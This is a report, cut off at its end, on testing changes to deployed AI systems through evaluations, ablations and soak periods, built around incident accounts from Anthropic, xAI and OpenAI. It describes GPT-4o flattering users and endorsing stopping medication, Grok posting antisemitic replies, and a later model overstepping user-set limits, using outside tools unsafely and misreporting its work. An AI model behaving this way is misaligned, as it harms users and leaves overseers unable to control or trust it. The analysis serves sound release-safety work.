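# Testing changes to deployed AI systems before release: broad per-model evaluations, ablations and soak periods

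## What changes in a deployed AI system, and the three safeguards

A deployed AI system is a language model that people use for real work, together with the instructions, software and servers that turn it into a product. Many such systems are agents, which can edit files or run commands over many steps as well as answer questions. Developers keep making changes to these systems, meaning any alterations that can affect what users receive. A regression is a loss of quality or good behaviour that a change causes. Three safeguards can expose a regression before it reaches everyone. Developers can run a broad set of evaluations (fixed tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) separately on every affected model. They can use ablations, which isolate the effect of each part of a change. They can also use soak periods, during which they limit a change's exposure and observe its effects.

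In April 2026, after a series of regressions got past its existing checks, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company promised to run a broad suite of per-model evaluations for every change to the system prompt (the standing instructions) of its coding agent, Claude Code, and to continue ablating that prompt line by line. For any change that could trade off against intelligence, it promised soak periods, a broader set of evaluations and gradual rollouts.

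### The layers behind an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the probabilities. Further training changes the weights, which can change answers on subjects the developer didn't intend to affect. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

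The same weights give different answers when the text before the question differs, and the developer controls much of that text. The system prompt, for example, comes before the user's first message in every conversation. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls (requests to read a file, run a command and so on) to 25 words. This changed the starting text of every session without changing the model's weights.

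Users can change default settings, but most don't, so a new default changes the product for most people. The important default for current models is reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model generates to work through a problem before it answers. More effort generally produces a better answer but takes longer and uses more tokens. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default from high to medium, and most users stayed at medium even after the company added notices about the setting.

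The harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, manages its context (the text it receives at each step) and runs its actions. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's harness to discard old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that resuming them would cost less.

The serving infrastructure, the machines and programs that run the weights and route requests to them, can also change. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company serves Claude on three families of chips and aims for the same quality on each. On 29 August 2025, a routine adjustment to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent more short requests to machines configured for very long inputs. Those requests got worse answers, although nobody had edited the model or its instructions.

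Ordinary software often fails in ways that a monitoring system can count. A program stops when it cannot parse its configuration file, and a server returns an error code when it cannot reach its database. A bad answer from a language model produces no such signal. The sampling procedure yields some text whatever the probabilities are, so the server still records a request that ends in a wrong or careless answer as a success. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on keeping large services running, picks response codes and latency (the time to respond) as the best metrics for its example web service. Both could stay flat while a coding agent got worse, and latency could even improve if the agent skipped checking its own work.

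Regressions are harder to detect because the same request can succeed once and fail the next time, even if the system hasn't changed. A user who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the system got worse or the failure was chance, and a developer with only a handful of complaints can't tell much better.

### Evaluations

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the basic terms. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and evaluators run several trials per task because outputs vary between runs. A grader is the logic that scores a trial. It may examine the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, or the outcome, which is the state of things afterwards. A flight-booking agent's transcript may end with a confirmation even though the database holds no reservation. Consistent success matters for a product that people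 rely on every day, and an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

Regression evals consist of tasks that the system already handles. It should pass nearly all of them, and a drop in the pass rate means that something has probably broken. Capability evals start with tasks that the system mostly fails, which give developers a target for improvement. Once the system passes these tasks reliably, they can move into the regression suite. Anthropic cites Descript, which makes a video-editing agent and keeps separate suites for the two purposes.

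A developer testing a change has reason to run both easy and hard task suites. If every version of an agent scores 100% on a suite of easy tasks, that suite can't reveal a change that hurts only on hard ones. A harder suite with a 50% pass rate can reveal such a change, but its score also varies more by chance.

Graders come in three types. A code grader checks something mechanical, such as whether the program's tests pass, whether a string matches, or whether the agent used a certain tool. It is fast, cheap to run and reproducible, but it tends to reject good answers in an unexpected form. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, in part because a grader checking for 96.124991… penalised 96.12. After Anthropic fixed the faults and put the model in a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. A measurement error that large could hide almost any regression.

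A model grader is another language model that scores the work against a written rubric. It can grade open-ended tasks, but its scores vary from run to run, and someone has to calibrate them against human judgement. Human graders, preferably experts, provide that judgement, but they are slow and expensive. Evaluations of coding agents usually combine unit tests, which are small automatic checks on pieces of code, with a model grader that scores the code's quality.

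A set of evaluations is broad if it covers behaviour the change was not meant to affect. When Anthropic built evals for web search in its chat product, it included questions that call for a search and questions that the model should answer from what it already knows. With only the first kind, developers could have tuned the product to search for almost everything. Similarly, an agent told to be brief will pass a test of brevity, so the evaluations also need to check whether the instruction changed its other behaviour.

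A per-model evaluation runs the same tasks separately on every model that will receive the change. This is necessary because models have different weights, so the same instruction affects their output probabilities differently. Anthropic notes that each of its models behaves slightly differently and that it tunes Claude Code before each release. Its Opus 4.7, for example, was markedly wordier than its predecessor. An instruction that makes one model less wordy may reduce useful reasoning in another, and an average over several models can hide a large loss on one of them. Anthropic therefore also told its developers to gate model-specific changes so that each applies only to its intended model.

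### Ablations

An ablation removes one part of a system or a change and measures the difference. For Claude Code, Anthropic uses the term to mean deleting lines from the system prompt to learn what each line does. When an evaluation of the whole release shows that the score fell, an ablation can show which line caused the drop.

Removing one line at a time can miss interactions, where two changes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. To measure an interaction, the developer needs four versions: with neither change, with each one alone, and with both. Ten lines allow 1,024 combinations, so in practice someone has to choose which pairs seem likely to interact.

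### Canaries and soak periods in ordinary software

Limited release under observation is much older than language models. Google defines canarying as releasing a change to only part of a service, for a limited time, and using the results to decide whether to continue. The small part that gets the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests, but releasing it to only 5% of traffic limits the overall error rate to 1%. Because a 1% error rate is easy to overlook, the operator must measure the canary and control separately. Comparing this week with last week is a poor substitute, since traffic also changes over time.

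After the canary, a gradual rollout extends the change to a growing share of users. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes feature flags, which turn a feature on for some users, usually 1 to 10% of them at the intermediate stage. Operators can reverse each of these changes independently, and this return to the previous version is called a rollback.

The soak period is the waiting time built into this process. Google's *Testing for Reliability* calls this "baking the binary". The upgraded servers go through an incubation period before the remaining servers are upgraded. The chapter says a canary "isn't really a test" because it exposes new code to unpredictable live traffic and does not always catch new faults.

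Amazon specifies how long to wait after each stage of a deployment. The engineer Clare Liguori described the practice in a 2020 article that Amazon Web Services (2021) reprinted in comments to the US standards agency NIST. She writes that some damage develops slowly and does not show while the deployment is under way. A typical pipeline therefore waits at least one hour after the new version reaches a single machine or a similarly small unit, at least 12 hours after the first geographical region, and two to four hours after each later group of regions. Reaching every region takes four or five business days. The pipeline may also require a minimum number of requests, say 100 to a particular function, to make it likely that customers have used the new code. If an alarm goes off during the wait, the system rolls back automatically. Configuration changes and feature flags go through the same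 steps as code, which is a sensible precedent for prompts and default settings.

Amazon's *Going faster with continuous delivery* gives another reason to wait even when every metric looks fine. Teams leave a change in production for a fixed time "to test our tests", to see whether someone outside the team finds a problem that the automated checks missed. This may be the more useful reason to wait with language models, because the alarms in Liguori's examples monitor faults, latency and machine load.

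A canary resembles an A/B test, a live experiment in which users are randomly assigned to the old or the new version, but the two differ in purpose and timescale. According to *Canary Release*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, operators want a canary rollout to finish in minutes or hours, while an A/B test can need days to gather enough data. A soak period long enough to detect slightly worse answers is closer to an A/B test.

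### One line, from draft to release

In an invented example, a company sells a coding agent that runs on a large, a medium and a small model. Users complain that the agent runs a project's entire test suite after every trivial edit, so a developer drafts a line for the system prompt: "Do not run the full test suite unless the user asks for it." A colleague reviews the draft and notices that the same release includes another team's new instruction to write shorter final reports. At this stage, the developer can still undo the change by deleting the sentence.

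The developer runs the evaluations on all three models, with both the old prompt and the new one. With the new prompt, the large and medium models still run the few tests that concern the edited file, and their scores don't drop. The small model stops testing and fixes fewer bugs. The developer therefore keeps the new line only in the prompts for the large and medium models. No user has encountered the fault, so its time to repair, in the terms of Google's chapter, is zero.

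The ablation then tests four versions of the prompt: with neither line, with each line alone, and with both. On a rubric for accurate reporting, the medium model loses one point with either line alone and six points with both. With both lines, the agent skips tests and, for brevity, leaves that out of its report. Neither team would have found this interaction by testing only its own line. The teams reword the instruction on reports, or withdraw one of the lines, and run the evaluations again. The company might also use replay here, regenerating answers to past user conversations with the candidate version and comparing them with the originals.

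The company's engineers then work with the new version for a week, which is called dogfooding. If they found a fault, the company would switch them back and keep the old prompt for everyone else, but they like the new version. However, their projects have fast, tidy test suites and most customers' projects do not, so customers may have a different experience. The company learns even less from staff use if employees run an experimental build, which is why Anthropic also promised to put more of its staff on the exact public version of Claude Code.

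The new prompt then goes to 1% of users as a canary. Error codes do not change, and sessions become faster, as the developer hoped. The company also tracks how often users undo the agent's edits. That figure looks normal for a day but rises on the second day of the soak period, because users have come back to work, run the full test suite themselves and found breakages from the previous afternoon. The developer sets the flag to zero, which returns the canary users to the old prompt, and sends the line back to the draft stage with an exception for edits that the user is about to commit.

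The revised line passes the evaluations and the ablation, soaks for three days at 1% and a week at 10%, and then goes to everyone on the two larger models. The company keeps the old prompt ready and can restore it within minutes if complaints mount, but it cannot undo code changes that customers have already merged.

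## Incident reports: prompts, settings and context handling

The regressions that led to Anthropic's promises affected Claude Code users between 4 March and 20 April 2026. Anthropic traced them to a lower default for reasoning effort, a fault in the handling of old reasoning, and two length limits in the system prompt. Nobody had retrained the models. The same changes affected Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents on Claude Code's harness. By Anthropic's account, developers who called the models through its API saw no difference.

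Nearly all the evidence on causes, here and in the other incidents below, comes from the companies that made the mistakes. Only they can read their code and evaluation results, including the results from before each release, and they write for customers they want to keep. Outsiders can still check symptoms. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, audited thousands of Claude Code session files, and the symptoms she reported aligned closely with Anthropic's three causes, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

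### Lower default effort: 4 March to 7 April

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 with the default reasoning effort set to high. Some users soon reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and this thinking counted against their usage limits. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and significantly lower latency on most tasks, and it avoided the occasional very long waits. On 4 March, Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a dialog in the product.

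The change involved no bug, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first treated this as a visibility problem, so it added notices at startup and an effort selector in the interface, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting more thinking. Most users still stayed at medium effort. On 7 April, after 34 days and more complaints, the company reversed the decision. By the time it published its report, Opus 4.7 defaulted to xhigh, a level above high, and every other model defaulted to high.

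I would be a mistake to blame the evaluations for this one.

The tests showed a loss of quality, and the people who read the results decided that shorter waits were worth it. They couldn't tell from an average over test tasks how much users would mind the loss. Anthropic hasn't published the figures, so outsiders can't judge whether "slightly" was a fair description. The complaints about frozen screens concerned Opus 4.6, but the new default also lowered the effort of Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. Anthropic gives no separate results for the two, and a per-model comparison might have shown that the change reduced Sonnet's quality to fix a problem that Sonnet barely had.

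The end date is somewhat uncertain. In *claude code thinking token blind spot*, a user's blog, arknill writes that quality did not recover for Pro and Max subscribers until version 2.1.117 on 21 April, which would make the period 48 days. Anthropic gives no version number for its reversal, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

### Reasoning cleared on every turn: 26 March to 10 April

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness sends the whole conversation again with each new message. Anthropic caches the processed form of earlier text so that the system doesn't have to process it again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained on Hacker News that all but the newest message normally come from the cache, but after an hour of inactivity the system has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ reported his extreme example of a session with 900,000 tokens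 of context, where a single message after a break could use up a significant part of the user's limit.

The conversation includes the model's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the history so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic planned to clear the older reasoning once, on the first request after an idle hour. The cache would be empty by then, so a shorter history would leave less to process. The harness would then go back to sending the full reasoning.

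After a session's first idle hour, the version that Anthropic released sent the API an instruction with every request to keep only the latest block of reasoning, and it continued to do so until the session's process ended. Suppose a user comes back from lunch to an agent that is rewriting a payment module. The agent decides to leave one odd-looking function alone because an older program depends on it. A few turns later, the function is still in the context but the reason for leaving it isn't, so the agent tidies it up. A message sent while the agent was using a tool counted as a new turn and removed even the reasoning behind the current task. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

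The bug also wasted the tokens that the change was supposed to save. Each deletion altered the history so that it no longer matched the cached copy, and the system had to process it again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were draining too fast.

The faulty code had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product as a user would), automated verification and dogfooding. The bug appears only after a long pause, so tests that run without one don't trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One, on message queuing, ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public build. The team took more than a week to find and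 confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April, 15 days after the change that introduced the bug.

Anthropic calls the stale session a corner case, which it was in the company's tests, but it may not be one for customers. 6keZbCECT2uB wrote that they often leave sessions idle for hours or days and then resume them with full context. Anyone who leaves an agent session open during a long meeting creates the same conditions. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions sit idle for more than an hour. Its testers could have used that number to decide how much effort the case deserved.

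### Length limits in the system prompt: 16 to 20 April

Anthropic says the wordiness of Opus 4.7 makes it smarter on hard problems but also produces more output tokens. The company tried to reduce the output through training, prompting and changes to how the product shows thinking. Two prompt instructions released with the model on 16 April set limits of 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for final responses. Only the limit on final responses had an exception for tasks that require more detail.

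Anthropic doesn't explain how the limits damaged the agent's coding. One likely explanation is that the agent does some of its reasoning in the text between tool calls. When it writes out what a failing test means and what it will try next, it has those sentences in its context for the next edit. With a limit of 25 words, it may have to leave out a step. This explanation fits the company's remark about hard problems, but nobody has published an experiment on these limits to confirm it.

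Anthropic tested the limits internally for several weeks and saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran. The company found the damage only because earlier complaints had already led it to investigate. Its engineers ran more ablations of the system prompt using a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April, four days after releasing them.

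That 3% is the report's only figure for lost quality, and it is hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give the number of tasks and trials or a margin of error. The figure could also mean either percentage points or a relative drop. From a score of 60, the first would leave 57 and the second 58.2. The number of evaluations in the broader set matters too, because in a set of thirty, a few would probably show drops that are only noise. Chance is a less likely explanation because two models fell on the same evaluation, but the report has no figure for Sonnet 4.6, which received the same limits. A later section calculates how many tasks a developer needs to detect a drop of three points. Acting on weak evidence was reasonable here because Anthropic only had to withdraw two sentences.

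Anthropic writes that the length limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", and elsewhere that this one addition had an outsized effect. Both can be true, because a line's effect can depend on the rest of the prompt. In the previous section's invented example, each of two lines lowered the score by one point alone, and together they lowered it by six. Deleting either line from the full prompt would then recover five points, and a developer who added the two results would count ten points of damage when the prompt had lost only six. An ablation of the full prompt measures what removing a line will gain, which is what Anthropic needed to know on 20 April. It doesn't measure how the line would affect results in a different prompt, and Anthropic doesn't say what the other changes were or whether it kept them.

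A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt even after the announced withdrawal. The user had written a script to counter five bad habits whenever the agent was about to write or edit a file or call another agent, and reported better output. InfoQ took this as validating Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is too weak for that, because the script addressed all five habits at once and only its author judged the results.

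### Complaints from overlapping faults

From 26 March to 7 April, some users had both the lower effort and the context bug. From 10 to 16 April they had neither, and then the length limits took effect. Each fault also affected a different part of the traffic. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. It began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems.

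Users had even less information. According to arknill, the product's changelog mentioned neither the clearing of reasoning nor the length limits, so a customer whose agent became forgetful in late March could not match the problem to an entry. Kris Kang, a head of product at the toolmaker JetBrains, said in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) that such silence leaves developers guessing whether the problem is their code, their prompt, the model or the tools. This affects detection as well as trust, because a complaint that names a date and a version is much better evidence than one that says Claude has got worse. Anthropic says specific, reproducible reports from users finally allowed it to find the faults.

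### Grok's deprecated instructions, July 2025

xAI had used ablation to trace a far cruder failure nine months earlier. Its chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X. The company's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, dates the start to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. An update to an "upstream code path", meaning code that runs before the request reaches the model, unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prompting towards the subject. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the bot.

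xAI's staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and, by their account, ran multiple ablations and other experiments on the instructions to find the wording responsible. They named three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values, and to reinforce whatever leanings the users in a thread had already shown, including hate speech. An instruction to match the tone of a thread does no harm in a thread about gardening, so a tester who tried it only on ordinary posts would have passed it.

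Ablation is easier when the fault is this obvious. An experimenter who removes a line and regenerates a few dozen replies can see whether the praise of Hitler has stopped, but a sample that small is too noisy to reveal a 3% drop. However, xAI didn't publish how often Grok misbehaved with all three lines or with each one removed, or say whether any line was enough by itself. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who copied the passage to his blog, wrote that the account was "presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had instead emphasized on 9 July that Grok was too compliant to user prompts.

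A check triggered by edits to the system prompt file would probably not have run, because by xAI's account the edit was to code and the old instructions came with it. A better trigger would be a change in the text the model actually receives. The developer could assemble the prompt exactly as the live service does, compare it with the last version that passed the evaluations, and block the release if the two differ. If code adds instructions only to certain requests, there is no single prompt to compare, so the developer would need to assemble prompts for a representative set of requests, including, in Grok's case, replies inside hostile threads.

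xAI removed the deprecated code, refactored the system and published the new system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publication lets outsiders read the instructions and object to them. It doesn't show them that the servers send the same text, though, and a gap of that kind may be just what opened on 7 July.

A canary release would have helped xAI, since staff saw the fault within hours, but it would have limited the damage less than it does in most products. Everyone on X can read Grok's replies, so a version that writes only 1% of them can still produce a reply that millions of people see in a screenshot.

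### Anthropic's commitments against its own failures

Anthropic made its promises in response to three faults, so a natural first test is whether keeping them from the start would have helped with those faults. The table shows this for each promise and fault, using judgements inferred from Anthropic's account.

| Promise | Lower default effort | Reasoning cleared every turn | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
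| Broad per-model evals for every change to Claude Code's system prompt | Would not apply | Would not apply | Yes, if the suite held the eval that fell |
| Continued ablation of each prompt line | Would not apply | Would not apply | Yes |
| New tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes | Would not apply | Would not apply | Perhaps |
| Model-specific changes reach only their intended model | Perhaps for Sonnet 4.6 | No | Yes for the two older models, no for Opus 4.7 |
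| Soak periods, broader evals and gradual rollouts where a change could cost intelligence | Earlier warning | Yes, if someone classed the change this way | Perhaps |
| More staff on the exact public build | Perhaps | In a minority of sessions | Perhaps |
| Better automated code review, with more repositories as context | No | Yes, in one later trial | No |

Anthropic's promises about prompts address the fault with the length limits well, which is unsurprising because the company found that fault with the same methods it now promises to use. Their value depends on what "broad" means and which models the evaluations include. The limits had already passed one set of evaluations for weeks, and they would have passed a second set of similar tasks too. According to InfoQ, Reddit users complained that Claude Code hands some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expect. If so,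 an evaluation of the main models alone could miss a prompt change that hurts only Haiku. One commenter pointed out that in an automated pipeline such a loss can go unnoticed until three tasks later.

The limits were meant to reduce Opus 4.7's wordiness, but Anthropic also applied them to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In response, Anthropic added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it works on a project. Keeping model-specific changes to the intended model therefore depends partly on an agent following those instructions. A test that fails whenever a model-specific line reaches the wrong model would be more reliable.

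The context bug poses the same difficulty as the Grok case. Nobody had edited the system prompt, so the promise to run evaluations for every prompt change would not have triggered any. The promise of soak periods covers any change that could trade off against intelligence, which on a plain reading includes deleting a model's reasoning. But someone has to make that judgement in advance, and Anthropic's team saw this change as an optimization that would clear some old text once. People are least likely to ask for a soak period when they are sure a change is harmless, and such changes can still contain bugs.

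The bug could begin only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a one-hour soak period, which Amazon sets after the first small stage of a deployment, would have ended at about the time the first session went wrong. A soak period of a day or two would have given the canary users plenty of stale sessions. The decline in their answers would have been hard to score, but cache misses are easy to count. Comparing the canary with the control would probably have shown resumed sessions missing the cache on turn after turn, without anyone having to read the answers.

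The other two promises would have helped less with this bug than they seem to. Having more staff use the public build would put more people in the customers' position, but the display change hid the fault in most command-line sessions on that build too. After the incident, Anthropic ran its code review tool again on the faulty code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, six days after it had fixed the bug, so the model its customers had in March would have missed it. The trial also covered only one known bug, so it did not measure how often the tool raises false alarms, and engineers stop reading a reviewer's warnings if too many are false.

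The change to the effort setting would have been the hardest for the promised measures to prevent, because Anthropic knew that medium effort reduced intelligence somewhat and chose it anyway. With a gradual rollout, the company could have learned more about how much users minded the loss by comparing complaints from people on medium with complaints from people still on high. It would have had to choose its measure carefully. Most users stayed on medium even after seeing notices about the setting, so a team that counted how many switched back would have concluded that people were content. Better information would not have guaranteed a better decision, since Anthropic tried several ways of explaining the new default after release before reversing it.

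Anthropic also promised to explain product decisions through a new X account, @ClaudeDevs, and in GitHub threads. LeadDev presented the specificity of the commitments as a standard for the rest of the industry. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told the outlet that developers most value updates during an incident, before anyone knows the cause. But the commitments don't include the length of a soak period, the share of users in a first stage or a list of evaluations, which makes it difficult for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic keeps its promises.

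### Later cases in 2026

Developers continued to report regressions in the product layer after April, usually in much less detail. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026), a post on a little-known blog, quotes messages from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex. On 15 May Sottiaux acknowledged complaints about GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the next day he wrote that his team had fixed two issues that "could explain" about 48 hours of degradation. OpenAI published no report on what the issues were, so outsiders can't tell whether an evaluation, an ablation or a longer soak would have caught them.

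OpenAI had the opposite problem with effort settings when it launched ChatGPT Work, which combined its chat and coding products, alongside the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*, Sottiaux conceded that the highest compute settings were too easy to reach and that users couldn't see clearly how fast those settings consumed their limits. OpenAI began adjusting the defaults. An evaluation of answer quality would not have caught this problem, since more compute tends to improve answers, so a test of a default also has to measure how quickly it uses up users' limits. Sottiaux also said that some existing multi-agent workflows, in which several agents share a job, had regressed. OpenAI redesigned the desktop app "in one bold move", as he put it, rather than rolling out the changes gradually.

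Metering faults are a useful comparison because software can count them. ASCII.jp's *Claude Code、誤って利用制限 影響ユーザーはリセット対応* (2026) reproduces a 19 June message in which Anthropic's @ClaudeDevs account announced that a bug had shown a wrong weekly limit to about 3% of Claude Code's Pro and Max subscribers and had blocked some of them from sending messages. Anthropic stated the share of users affected and announced the repair on the day the bug appeared. It needed more than a week to find the cause of the stale sessions in March, and it has never said how many users had them.

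## Incident reports: training and serving infrastructure

A developer who suspects a line in the system prompt can delete it and rerun the evaluations the same afternoon. Changes made in training are harder to isolate because training blends the effects of every adjustment into one set of weights. To find out what one adjustment did, the developer has to train another version of the model without it. Faults in the serving infrastructure are also hard to trace, because they may affect only some machines, and an engineer who tries the same request on a healthy machine sees nothing wrong.

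### GPT-4o's sycophantic update, April 2025

By early May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. Each update starts with a model already trained on a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to imitate good responses written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

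OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to this process independently, then combines them in a single model and evaluates that model for launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

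An invented example shows how that can happen. A user announces a plan to quit a steady job and sell painted stones. A frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on the signals that favour agreeable answers, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. With 90% of the weight on the primary signal, the frank answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. Moving ten percentage points of weight to the other signals narrows this to 7.2 to 6.6. Either this change or a second one of the same size would have passed a test on its own, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 6.9 to 6.8, so training now pushes the model towards flattery.

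OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part", and it hasn't published the ablation that would settle the question, which would mean retraining the model with each change left out. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but saw no sign of a broad effect. Nathan Lambert, in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), points out that such features are hard to test because each user's memory differs. OpenAI would have to invent a set of personas that covers normal use, and he thinks complete coverage is almost impossible. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who judges an answer also wrote the prompt. Users who press a thumbs-up button are judging answers to their own prompts.

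### What OpenAI tested, and the testers' unease

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. It ran evaluation datasets on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Internal experts spent time talking to the model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers, and their usage patterns. Lambert estimates that these checks amount to hundreds of signals.

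Most of the evaluation results looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The omission is surprising because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and the company's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. They hadn't made that work part of the release process.

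The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they worried more about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back based on their feedback alone, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

Those signals were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, then used the same kind of data to judge it in the A/B test. A model that has learned to earn approval by flattery should do well in such a test. Adding more users would have measured their approval more precisely without showing whether the answers were good for them. A longer test might have helped, since people can enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it. In its first statement on the rollback,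 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Lambert explains the decision by saying that AI researchers make progress by raising scores on good benchmarks, so trusting a gut feeling over a measurement goes against their habits. He adds that odd behaviour is common in new models, and that testers often can't say what is wrong. This is a fair defence of the people who made the decision, because a company that stopped every release when somebody felt uneasy would release very little. Lambert does criticise OpenAI for making its training more complicated faster than it extended its evaluations. He also suspects that many people at leading laboratories use special prompts or model versions, and so don't see what an average user gets. Anthropic had a similar problem a year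 later, when many of its staff were not using the public build of Claude Code.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, completed it on Friday 25 April, and watched early usage and feedback for the next two days. Meanwhile, users were sharing screenshots in which ChatGPT praised whatever they wrote, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). One person reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

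By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly, and on Monday it started to restore the previous model. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt edit was also an emergency change that affected every user, and OpenAI hasn't said how it tested the new wording.

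About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI monitored the update for two days after everyone already had it, so the monitoring could shorten the harm but couldn't limit how many people were exposed. If the company had spent those two days with the update at 5% of users, a twentieth as many people would have received it. It is less certain that OpenAI would have noticed the problem, since the A/B test had already shown the model to a small group and the result was favourable. A longer stage would have helped only if someone had read the conversations that users complained about, or had measured something other than approval.

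### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

OpenAI responded by making behaviour a formal part of launch approval. It promised to treat hallucination (confident false statements), deception, unreliability and personality faults as possible reasons to block a release. It also promised to block releases based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when the A/B test looks good. It added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and, for some updates, planned an "alpha" stage in which volunteer users try a model before launch and comment on it directly.

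The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it did not describe the changes in enough detail in its release notes. It promised to announce even subtle updates from then on, along with their known limitations.

An evaluation for sycophancy closes the gap in testing that caused this incident. The promise to act on testers' judgement is more useful against unforeseen faults but harder to keep, because OpenAI gave no rule for how many testers must object or how strongly. Two later decisions show how OpenAI responded when its tests found a loss.

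In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It continued without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Because it had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, an evaluation that scored only completed tasks would have recorded the changes as progress. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, told the *Journal* that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it overcome obstacles. The company had not yet found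 what in the training caused the regression.

OpenAI made the opposite choice on 29 October 2026 with an update to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The update made answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the company's own technical addendum showed higher rates of factual error than the version of 7 October on all six metrics. Scores on its health evaluations fell too:

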